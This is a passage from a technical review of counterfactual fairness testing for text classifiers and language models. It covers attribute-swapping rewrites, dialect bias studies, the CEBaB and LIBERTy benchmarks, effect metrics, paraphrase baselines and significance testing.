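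A model that rewrites a whole passage may rely on stereotypes to predict which other details would change with the protected attribute. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) tries two approaches on records about people. One changes only the protected attribute. In the other, a small Llama 3 model also changes whatever it predicts the attribute would affect. The researchers give it no causal rules, so its predictions depend on what it learned in training. If such a model predicts that mothers work part-time, it will write part-time work into the women's versions, and testers may then blame the classifier for a difference that the rewriting model introduced.

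Gat and colleagues generate several versions of a text and average the effects, which makes any single guess less important. Averaging does not help if every version contains the same stereotype. Fryer and colleagues reduced the risk by only removing references to marginalised groups, never asking LaMDA to add them. A tester who needs changes in both directions can compare the words the model adds when it turns men into women with those it adds when it turns women into men. The tester can also have the model change the attribute back and check what still differs from the original.

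### Checking each rewrite

Programs and language models can reject most bad rewrites before people read any. When building a training set, Gat and colleagues used a small predictor for each concept and dropped rewrites that changed a concept meant to stay fixed. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests software that grades call-centre staff. It uses Claude 4 Sonnet to check whether each altered transcript keeps its meaning, and retries failures up to three times. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), which is not about fairness, uses a language model to score the original and the rewrite for qualities such as confidence and sentiment, and to flag invented figures.

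| Requirement | Automatic check | What people should look for |
|---|---|---|
| The concept changed | A classifier trained to detect it | Indirect references, such as a hijab |
| Other concepts stayed | A predictor for each concept | Altered qualifications, places or dates |
| The text is fluent | A language model's rating | Contradictions, such as Christians demanding sharia law |
| The length is similar | A word count | Added or missing details |
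| The tone is the same | A language model's scores for both versions | Changes in politeness, formality or confidence |
| The correct label is the same | None that is reliable | Whether both texts deserve the same result |

People who judge whether a rewritten passage meets the last requirement should be familiar with the group concerned. Fryer and colleagues note that all their raters were white citizens of Western countries, which may have affected what they considered a neutral substitute.

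A language model used to check rewrites may also miss faults that it would make itself. If it associates female lawyers with family law, it probably won't flag a rewrite that adds this specialty. The classifier under test is the worst choice of judge, because rejecting rewrites that change its output would remove the failures that the tester is looking for.

Strict checks also have a drawback, because they favour easy texts. On the comments about Islam that plain deletion handled well, the word list succeeded 98.5% of the time and LaMDA 75%, both well above their overall rates. Testers should therefore report how many texts they discarded and how those differed from the ones they kept.

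### CAFFE: fairness tests as software tests

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) borrows the format of software testing. In its framework, CAFFE, each test case records the prompts and their purpose, any earlier conversation, the model's version and settings, and how similar two answers must be to pass. Others can then repeat the test under the same conditions.

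CAFFE generates new prompts from known stereotypes instead of rewriting existing passages. The researchers took 1,508 sentence pairs from the CrowS-Pairs dataset and had GPT-4o mini reduce each to a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity, gay men and straight men. They corrected the results by hand. GPT-4o mini then turned each triple into pairs of prompts for four purposes: asking questions, requesting recommendations, giving instructions and requesting clarification. After about twelve pairs, further ones added little new vocabulary, so the researchers used twelve for each triple and purpose, or 72,384 pairs in all.

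They sent a sample of 10,858 pairs to three models and compared the two answers to each pair. With a required similarity of 0.9, GPT-4o mini failed 75.05% of the pairs, Mistral-7B 88.50% and Llama-2-7B 92.56%.

These failure rates are weak evidence of unfairness. The researchers tried three measures of similarity and chose latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by patterns of word use, largely because it flagged the most pairs. A measure based on BERT flagged at most 6.32% of GPT-4o mini's pairs. Without human judgements of which answers were unfair, nobody can tell which measure is more accurate. The failure rates depend just as much on the similarity threshold. In a later run with question prompts, GPT-4o mini failed 71.30% of pairs at a threshold of 0.9. The median similarity was 0.825, so more than half would have passed at 0.7, the threshold in the paper's worked example.

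Many of the paired prompts also call for different answers. In one pair, the first prompt is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and the second is about straight men. A good answer about gay men might well mention homophobia. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that different answers can both be appropriate, and they leave the final judgment to the tester.

The CAFFE paper reports that CAFFE finds more failures than METAL, an earlier framework. For Llama-2, the failure rate was 0.938 with CAFFE and about 0.32 with METAL on toxicity detection, 0.990 and 0.68 on sentiment analysis, and about 0.92 with both on question answering. But METAL's figures come from its own study, which used different prompts and judged answers differently, so the higher rates may not mean that CAFFE is more accurate. CAFFE's test-case format is the more useful part for testing a classifier,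 with failures measured by the difference in scores instead of the similarity of answers.

### Dialect

A text can signal race without naming any group. In a matched-guise experiment, a method from sociolinguistics, people hear recordings in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this method to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). One of their texts in African American English begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "cus they be feelin too real". Its counterpart in standard American English replaces "I be" with "I am" and "cus they be feelin" with "because they feel".

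They placed each text in a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured how probable the model considered words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". For a word $w$ and $n$ pairs of texts, with $a_i$ in African American English and $s_i$ in standard English, the association with African American English is the average log ratio

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(w \mid a_i)}{P(w \mid s_i)}.$$

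If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the first text and 0.01 after the second, that pair contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A positive average links the word to African American English.

The researchers tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models tended to associate speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Of the jobs tested, the models linked cook, soldier and guard most strongly to the dialect, and psychologist, professor and economist least strongly. In invented trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of texts in African American English and 62.1% of texts in standard English. For defendants convicted of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

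When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the strongest associations were all positive. Training with human feedback had improved these open stereotypes without significantly changing the hidden ones that dialect triggered. Larger models showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice.

#### Whether the meaning stayed the same

Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations, and about 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect. The unpaired tweets are more realistic, because dialect and topic are correlated in practice, but they can't isolate the effect of dialect. The percentages above combine both kinds of text. The researchers say the results were consistent overall, but only the figures for the pairs measure the effect of dialect alone.

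Even a translation can change more than dialect. "Cus" and "feelin" are informal as well as dialectal, so a model might be reacting to informality. To check this, Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or non-standard text could not adequately explain the results. Individual features, such as "be" for habitual actions or a missing "is", also triggered the stereotypes.

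Other sets of pairs are less careful. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) lists all 15 of its pairs. In one, "I am exhausted after working all day" becomes "I be tired as hell after workin all day", which adds a mild swear word and describes a habit, whereas the original could be about one day. In another, both versions contain "ain't" and differ only in "doing" and "doin".

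*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses back-translation to check meaning. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated 17,479 real tweets into standard English and then back. If a classifier gives the original and the back-translation the same label, the translation has probably kept what matters for that label. The researchers therefore measure

$$P(y_{\text{original}} = y_{\text{standard}} \mid y_{\text{original}} = y_{\text{back}}),$$

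the share of such tweets whose standard English version also gets the same label. They use only back-translations that native speakers judged natural, because a back-translation that had drifted towards standard English would prove little.

Google's Gemma 3 gave the original tweet and its standard English version the same sentiment label in 84.9% of all pairs and 86.6% of the pairs that passed both checks. The difference is within the stated uncertainty, so faulty translation does not seem to explain most of Gemma's changed labels. Requiring pairs to pass both checks also selects tweets on which the classifier is stable, which could make dialect bias look smaller than it is.

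Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the examples. In 91.3% of cases, all three agreed on whether the translation had kept the meaning. This figure measures only their agreement, so the share of translations that kept the meaning could be higher or lower.

All six models tested in the study were more likely to continue African American English text in standard English than in the same dialect, so a model asked to change only the religion in such a post might also standardise the dialect. Earlier work found that artificial African American English understates the effects of the real dialect, so it is better to translate real African American English texts into standard English than the reverse.

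#### Newer models

Dialect bias persists in models newer than those Hofmann and colleagues tested, but its size varies. The six open models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gave the two dialects different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Ullasci and colleagues made three models assign the writer of each text one of two jobs, software engineer or janitor. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose software engineer for 7 of the 15 standard English texts and 1 of the 15 in African American English. Llama 3.2 chose it for 14 and 12, and Phi-4 Mini for 13 of each. These job results are only suggestive, because there were so few pairs and some were poorly matched.

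In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model to rate the same 2,019 translated tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet alone, most differences were small to moderate. The average gap in how articulate the tweets seemed always favoured standard English and was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the paired differences. The gap for determination was below 0.2.

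The gaps generally grew when the models were given both versions together, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. A system that ranks job applicants might compare texts this way, so testing one text at a time could understate its bias. However, real applicants rarely write the same message in two dialects. When the content is identical, a model rating both texts has little besides dialect to distinguish them.

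Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. When the tweets were shown side by side, this increased the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues' finding that open bias is weaker than hidden bias. But Hofmann and colleagues tested open bias by asking about African Americans without showing any dialect, whereas these prompts included both a dialect label and a tweet in that dialect. A model could describe African Americans favorably in general and still mark down a tweet in African American English, with or without a label.

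## Checking the methods against known effects

Suppose a tester estimates that changing an applicant's gender moves a classifier's score by 0.05. The tester cannot confirm this estimate on real CVs, because nobody has the CV that a woman would have written as a man. The tester therefore has to check the method on data for which the true effect is known. Researchers have produced such data by paying people to edit real texts and by generating both versions of a text from a causal model they built.

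### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Abraham and colleagues built the CEBaB dataset from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited each review to make the food, service, ambiance or noise good, bad or unmentioned, and left everything else alone. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" became "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five workers judged each text, and in 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

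The researchers compared a classifier's scores for the two versions and tested how closely six methods could estimate the difference without the edited version. The methods included *CausaLM*'s forgetting, iterative nullspace projection and the simple comparison of average scores.

None of the methods beat a crude baseline overall, although two matched it on some measures of error. In place of the missing edit, the baseline uses another customer's review, picked at random from those that appear to have the right value for all four aspects. For the lobster review with a friendly waiter, it could pick "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." The baseline had an advantage, though, because it used the new value of the changed aspect. Forgetting and nullspace projection can only remove a concept, so they give the same estimate whether the service becomes good or goes unmentioned.

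Matching uses a similar real text in place of the missing version. In a CV test, the tester would find the man's CV most similar to a given woman's and subtract her score from his. Gat and colleagues report that matching can be 1,000 times faster than rewriting with a language model, but on CEBaB it was much less accurate. Rewriting by ChatGPT, with three examples in the prompt, had an average error of 0.30. The baseline's error was 0.58, and choosing a review at random when only the changed aspect had to match gave 0.66. The best matching method had an error of 0.52. The researchers trained its encoder, a network that turns a text into a representation, to place reviews close to ChatGPT's rewrites of them. Averaging over the ten closest matches reduced the method's error to 0.46.

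CEBaB has limits as a standard for fairness tests. Its reviews are short, and none of its four aspects is a protected attribute. The editors could only guess what the original customer would have written after a better meal, so the "true" effects are approximations.

### CVs generated from equations

In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues avoid the guesswork by writing the causal model themselves. They built three datasets of texts that average more than 300 words.

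| Dataset | Text | What the classifier predicts | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | Personal statement | Candidate's quality, in three levels | Gender, race and age affect education, which affects experience and other qualifications, which affect quality |
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical | Gender, race and age affect the nurse's career, and all of these affect the risk |
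| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | The disease causes the symptoms |

One of the published CVs belongs to a 41-year-old Black woman with a high-school education, nine years of experience and low socioeconomic status. Her gender $G$ is coded as 0 (a man's would be 1), her race $R$ as 0 and her age group $A$ as 1. The equations below show what would change if she were a man. The equations are real, but the last number in each, the random input, is invented. $E$, $W$, $S$, $V$ and $C$ stand for education, work experience, socioeconomic status, volunteering and certificates. Each result is rounded to the nearest permitted level.

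| Concept | Equation | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | $0.4(R+A+G)+0$ | 0.40, high school | 0.80, bachelor's degree |
| Work experience | $0.5A+0.3E+0.1$ | 0.60, 6–10 years | 0.90, 6–10 years |
| Socioeconomic status | $0.45E+0.25A+0.1$ | 0.35, low | 0.80, medium |
| Volunteering | $0.2E+0.3S-0.3$ | −0.30, no | 0.20, no |
| Certificates | $0.15(E+W)+0.1$ | 0.25, no | 0.40, no |
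| Quality | $0.3(E+V+C+W)+0.1$ | 0.40, not recommended | 0.70, potential hire |

GPT-4o then writes one statement from the woman's values and another from the man's. For both, it also receives the same persona (a motive for the career, a skill and a family anecdote) and the same template (an outline taken from a real personal statement). It does not receive the equations.

A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely ones, so two runs on the same values could produce quite different statements, and a change in the classifier's score might be due to chance. The researchers therefore use deterministic decoding, which always picks the most likely word. On its own, this would give every applicant with the same values the same bland statement, but the personas and templates restore some variety.

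With deterministic decoding, the same prompt always yields the same text, but a slightly different prompt can still yield a rather different one. In the published pair for this applicant, only her socioeconomic status changes, from low to medium. Both statements mention the family dinner she interrupted to explain a marketing test, but only the medium-status one mentions that she has led teams. A classifier that gives higher scores for leadership would therefore appear to respond to social class. The researchers define this as part of the true effect because GPT-4o's writing belongs to the causal model, but a tester interested only in class would not want to count it.

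Some intended changes also don't appear in the texts. Human annotators found 97.9% of the intended values in the interviews and 100% in the forum posts, but only 84.7% in the CVs. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive details.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

An effect on a classifier with three categories is a list of three changes in probability. Call the true list $r$ and a method's estimate $m$. The error distance averages three measures of how far apart they are:

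$$\mathrm{ED}=\frac{1}{3}\left[\lVert r-m\rVert+\left(1-\frac{r\cdot m}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}\right)+\bigl|\lVert r\rVert-\lVert m\rVert\bigr|\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary distance between the lists, the second compares only their directions, and the third compares only their sizes. If the true effect is (−0.20, 0.05, 0.15) and the estimate is (−0.10, 0, 0.10), the terms are 0.12, 0.03 and 0.11, and the error distance is 0.09.

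The second term can reach 2 however small the effects are. Suppose gender barely affects a classifier's output, with a true effect of (0.01, −0.01, 0), and a method estimates (−0.01, 0.01, 0). Both effects are close to zero, but the error distance is 0.68. A method can therefore get a high error distance from trivial mistakes about concepts that barely affect the output, and a fairness tester hopes the protected attribute is one of these concepts.

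Order-faithfulness measures whether a method ranks effects correctly, for example by estimating a larger effect for education than for race when a CV screener depends more on education. For one text and two concept changes, with true effects $r_1$ and $r_2$ and estimates $m_1$ and $m_2$, order-faithfulness is the share of categories in which $r_1-r_2$ and $m_1-m_2$ have the same sign. Suppose a change of race raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.02 and a change of education raises it by 0.30. A method that estimates 0.10 and 0.15 ranks the two effects correctly for this category, even though both estimates are wrong.

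Guessing the order at random would give about 0.5. A method can score lower if it often estimates the same effect for both changes, because a tie counts as an error unless the true effects are also tied. This may be why rewriting scored only 0.10 with Llama 3.1 on the disease data.

### How the methods scored

Toker and colleagues tested the methods on five classifiers. They trained three (DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen 2.5 model) on LIBERTy texts and prompted the other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. Every matching method averaged over the three closest texts from a pool of 500.

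| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without further training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
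| LEACE (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best encoder is a DeBERTa model trained on the same task as the classifiers. It did best when the classifier was also a trained DeBERTa (0.16 and 0.88) and much less well with GPT-4o (0.48 and 0.70). For GPT-4o on CVs, rewriting had a lower error than matching (0.43 against 0.50) but ranked the effects slightly worse. On CEBaB, Gat and colleagues found that matching with an encoder trained to predict the star rating was no better than random matching, with an error of 0.66. An encoder trained to predict quality will also tend to match a woman's CV with a man's of similar quality, which could hide an effect of gender that occurs through education.

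LEACE's average covers only the disease data and the three trained classifiers. On the same data and classifiers, rewriting scored 0.59 and 0.47, so the two methods are closer than they appear in the table. The paper also describes fitting LEACE to the last layer of each model and applying it to the first, where its guarantee would not hold. LEACE's low scores may therefore be due more to this setup than to concept erasure in general.

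### Why rewriting did worse on LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues point out that people and language models both change as little of the text as they can when they edit. A method that imitates human editors therefore scores well on CEBaB. LIBERTy, however, derives the changed version from equations that Gemini never saw. To produce the male version of the applicant above, Gemini would have had to guess that he would have a bachelor's degree and a higher socioeconomic status.

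This can't be the whole explanation, because rewriting did worst on the disease data (0.67 and 0.36), where there is little to guess. Five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom, so changing one of them should leave the others unchanged. Part of the problem may be that GPT-4o writes each version from scratch, so the true effect includes the classifier's reaction to incidental changes in wording that Gemini's light edits do not reproduce. A matched post differs in wording too, but GPT-4o wrote it, and averaging three matches reduces some of the differences. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

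A better prompt would probably not have closed the gap. The researchers used the three trained classifiers to compare four prompts on the CV data. They call the prompt that names the confounders and mediators the best, but another did better by their own figures. That prompt lists all the other concepts and lets Gemini adjust any that are causally linked. It scored 0.54 and 0.58, against 0.57 and 0.54 for the one they call best. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, and a newer one may rewrite better.

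Researchers can still use rewriting to test the direct effect, which requires changing only the signs of gender. LIBERTy measures the total effect, which is harder to capture by editing.

### What synthetic text leaves out

Matching probably performs better on LIBERTy than it would on real CVs. LIBERTy's random inputs are independent of one another, so two applicants with the same listed concepts have no hidden differences linked to gender. Real men and women with the same listed qualifications may differ in unrecorded ways, and matching would include those differences in its estimate of gender's effect.

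In LIBERTy, GPT-4o wrote the texts that it later classified. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that when one family of models both writes and scores CVs, its preference for its own style can distort the measured bias, and recommends using different families for the two tasks. This problem affects GPT-4o's results but not those of LIBERTy's other four classifiers.

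Models may also behave more alike on synthetic text. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used LIBERTy's disease data to map the concepts that three newer language models rely on. The models relied on similar concepts for the disease data but quite different ones for real film reviews. This is only suggestive, because the two tasks differ in other ways besides the origin of the text. There is also no known correct map to compare these maps with, because LIBERTy's equations describe how the texts were generated, and a classifier may reach its prediction in some other way.

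Without known equations, a tester can run a weaker check. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* describes measuring the share of altered records that break a known dependency, for example by giving a 25-year-old 20 years of work experience. A low rate shows that the records are possible, but not that they are what would have happened if the protected attribute had been different.

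### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

The same pairs show how much each classifier's output changes when a concept changes. To measure this sensitivity, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in probability over all categories, which gives a value from 0 to 2, and then average over texts and concept changes. The built-in effect is the same measure for the true label, calculated from the equations.

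| Classifier | CV: race | CV: gender | CV: age | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.715 | 0.432 | 0.613 | 0.350 | 1.192 | 0.758 |
| T5 | 0.742 | 0.398 | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.743 | 0.512 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.522 | 0.361 | 0.503 | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.397 | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 |
| GPT-4o | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.355 | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 |
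| Built-in effect | 0.636 | 0.369 | 0.913 | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 |

In their summary, Toker and colleagues write that proprietary language models are markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of training after pretraining, but GPT-4o is the only proprietary model they tested. Its reaction is smaller than the built-in effect in five of the six columns. For race in the violence data, its reaction is larger than the built-in effect (0.724 against 0.484) and larger than that of any other classifier.

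The evidence for the suggested cause is also thin. On CVs, GPT-4o's reaction to race is about two-thirds of the built-in effect, while its reaction to education is only half (0.679 against 1.357), so it is not especially insensitive to race. Llama's sensitivity in the violence data is between 0.208 and 0.227 for every concept, including the nurse's department, so it seems to react weakly to everything. Neither model had learned from LIBERTy's data, so there was no reason to expect them to match its equations. GPT-4o's prompts also included an instruction to take demographic details into account, which an employer's prompt presumably would leave out.

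#### Sensitivity through mediators

In the CV equations, race and gender affect quality only through education and what follows from it. Like the invented experience-only classifier, a screener that applied the quality equation exactly would pass every name-swap test, yet its sensitivity to race would be about 0.636. A high sensitivity is therefore not unfair in itself, and a sensitivity below the built-in effect doesn't show that a classifier ignores race.

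Path-specific fairness would permit the part of the effect that runs through education if the employer considers that path legitimate. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) bases such choices on the legal idea of business necessity, which lets an employer use a factor that the job justifies even if this leaves a gap between groups. In the paper's example, an analyst generating profiles of job applicants treats education as such a factor, so sex may affect salary through education but not through employment status alone. An employer could apply the same rule to a CV screener if education matters for the job.

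In the equations for the violence data, gender and race also affect the risk directly, so a classifier that ignored a nurse's gender would predict less accurately. Using gender might be acceptable if the hospital wants to protect nurses at risk, but not if it wants to avoid hiring them.

A tester could find out how much of GPT-4o's 0.417 is a direct effect of race by changing the race in each CV's list of values, keeping education and everything after it at the original levels, and regenerating the text. Any remaining change in the score would come from race itself or from incidental changes in the wording.

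## Measuring the difference and separating it from noise

Some of the change a tester measures has nothing to do with the protected attribute. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave a small language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 919 medical exam questions about individual patients. They had left out questions in which the patient's gender matters clinically. When they swapped the gender, the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed 14.1%. A gap this large would arise by chance about 27% of the time if swapping gender had no more effect than paraphrasing.

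The gender swap changed 14.9% of answers, but the paraphrase changed 14.1%, so the model's answers seem to depend heavily on wording. Without the paraphrase figure, the swap result would look like serious gender bias. In a 70-billion-parameter version, the swap changed 7.4% of answers and the paraphrase 6.0%, and that gap is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.04). Gender probably had some effect of its own in that version, but the difference was only 1.4 percentage points.

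### Why every edit changes the wording too

A tester can't change the gender in a text without changing words, and those words differ in more than gender. Replacing "Greg" with "Emily" also changes how often the name appeared in the model's training data and which words usually occur near it. Tonneau and colleagues found that the result can also depend on which signal of the attribute the tester chooses, so "the effect of gender" has no single value. Yang and colleagues argue that counterfactual tests violate treatment variation irrelevance, the statistical assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect.

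A tester can define the change very narrowly and claim only to have measured the effect of that particular edit. A tester can also try many versions of the edit and check that the effect persists. Yang and colleagues instead measure how much harmless edits change the output, and count only any change beyond that amount as evidence about the concept.

### What to compare the change with

Their main comparison is the paraphrase baseline, the change in output caused by rewording of the same size that leaves the meaning alone. They produce the paraphrases as follows:

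1. Work out what share of the text's tokens the swap changed.
2. Ask another language model, here OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to reword the original so that the meaning stays the same and the same share of tokens changes.
3. Measure the share that actually changed. If it is more than half a percentage point off, ask again, up to 50 times.
4. If no attempt comes close enough, use the closest one that does not exceed the target.

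One patient in the data described "a somewhat intense ache" after sneezing. The gender swap changed one of the text's 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

The size of an edit affects how many answers change. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens changed 6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to a question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, and paraphrases that changed 60% of the tokens changed 14%. Comparing a one-word swap with a heavy paraphrase can therefore hide the swap's effect, while comparing an extensive rewrite with a light paraphrase can make any such rewrite look important.

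Yang and colleagues also use two simpler comparisons, which rule out less.

| Comparison | What the tester does to the original | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Nothing, but runs it again | The model answers at random to some extent |
| Fixed sentence | Adds the same irrelevant sentence to every text | The model reacts to any small addition |
| Paraphrase of equal size | Rewords as much as the swap did | The model reacts to wording, and more so to larger edits |

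Their fixed sentence for patients' messages was "A family member came with me to the appointment."

Repeated sampling is necessary whenever a language model picks its words partly at random. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each through a medical agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, changing nothing between runs. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the disagreement rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its developer predicted it.

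Deterministic decoding (a "temperature" of 0) removed the disagreement in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. A model they used through an online service still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time. A tester should therefore measure the rate of inconsistency at the settings the real system uses, even if those settings are supposed to be deterministic.

For name swaps, a tighter control is another name from the same group, like the second woman's name suggested above for "Heidi". *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, tested both a change of gender and a change from "Keisha" to "Aaliyah", also a Black woman's name. For tests that insert a word, a neutral word can serve as a placebo. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) put "White", "Black" or "standing" in the same position. Averaged over five models, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy,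 changed by +0.025, +0.102 and −0.008 respectively. "Black" clearly had a larger effect than "standing", but one placebo word is too few to show how much the effects of neutral words vary.

### Flip rate, divergence and signed effect

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the predicted class changes. It is easy to understand, but it leaves out changes that do not cross the decision boundary, and it counts a change in score from 0.51 to 0.49 the same as one from 0.99 to 0.01.

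The Jensen-Shannon divergence uses the probabilities themselves. Let $P$ be the classifier's probabilities for the original text, $Q$ those for the changed text, and $M$ the average of the two. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)},$$

where $k$ runs over the categories. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two versions have no category in common. Like the counterfactual token fairness gap, it has no sign.

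For direction, Yang and colleagues use a regression on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is 0 at $p = 0.5$ and has no upper or lower limit. Let $d_i$ be +1 if the swap turned text $i$ from male to female and −1 if it did the reverse, and let $\Delta_i$ be the log-odds for the swapped text minus the log-odds for its paraphrase. The model is

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

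with $\varepsilon_i$ for everything else. Because $d_i$ is always +1 or −1, the least-squares estimate of $\beta$ is just the average of $d_i\Delta_i$. If it is negative, the female versions get lower scores.

Three invented CVs show how differently the measures behave. To keep the arithmetic short, the last column compares each pair directly, without a paraphrase.

| Probability of an interview, man's CV → woman's CV | Flip? | Divergence | Change in log-odds |
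|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.52 → 0.48 | Yes | 0.001 | −0.16 |
| 0.85 → 0.95 | No | 0.021 | +1.21 |

Only the smallest change flips the classifier's decision. The top and bottom rows have the same divergence, although one favours the man and the other the woman. Their log-odds changes average zero, even though the classifier treated the man and the woman differently on both CVs. A tester therefore needs a signed measure to find a consistent disadvantage and an unsigned one to find changes that cancel out when averaged.

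#### A gender effect that hardly changes any answers

Yang and colleagues applied all three measures to Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled by occupation and gender. They took 4,472 biographies, split equally among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, and asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B which of the two professions each person had. Swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, and the excess divergence was 0.005. But the signed effect was −0.485, which means that changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, far more than chance could explain.

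What half a unit means depends on where a text starts.

| Probability of "professor" before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.44 | 0.92 |

The flip rate hardly changed because few biographies had log-odds near those in the first row. Qwen's log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, and at log-odds of 15 the probability rounds to 1 both before and after the shift.

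An employer who uses only the predicted label could reasonably regard such an effect as minor. It would matter more if the classifier were often unsure, or if somebody ranked people by score. But −0.485 is an average over mostly clear-cut texts, and the shift in borderline texts could be larger or smaller, so it is worth estimating separately for texts with a starting probability between, say, 0.2 and 0.8.

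### Testing whether the excess is real

Divergence gives one number per text, so a paired t-test is enough:

1. For each text, compute the divergence between the original and the swapped version, and subtract the divergence between the original and the paraphrase. Call the result $D_i$.
2. Compute the average $\bar{D}$ and standard deviation $s$ of these results over all $n$ texts.
3. Compute $t = \bar{D}/(s/\sqrt{n})$.
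4. Look up how often a value of $t$ this large would occur if the true average were zero. That is the p-value.

With 100 texts, an average of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.02, $t$ is 2 and the p-value is 0.024. The same calculation works for the signed effect, with $d_i\Delta_i$ in place of $D_i$.

The flip rate belongs to a whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap, which imitates collecting the data again:

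1. Draw $n$ texts at random from the dataset with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep each text together with its swapped version and its paraphrase.
2. Compute the flip rate for the swaps minus the flip rate for the paraphrases.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is zero or negative.

A tester who checks several attributes, tasks and measures must correct for the number of tests. If twelve independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.004 for twelve tests. At that threshold, the p-value of 0.024 above is no longer significant.

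The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05k/m$, where $k$ is its place in the order, and reports that effect and all those before it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, applied it to 36 comparisons planned in advance.

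Corrections make small effects harder to detect, so it helps to calculate the required sample size first. To have an 80% chance of meeting the significance threshold of 0.004, the true average of $D_i$ must be about $3.5/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. With 100 texts, that is 0.35 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 300 texts.

### Gender and style in medical triage

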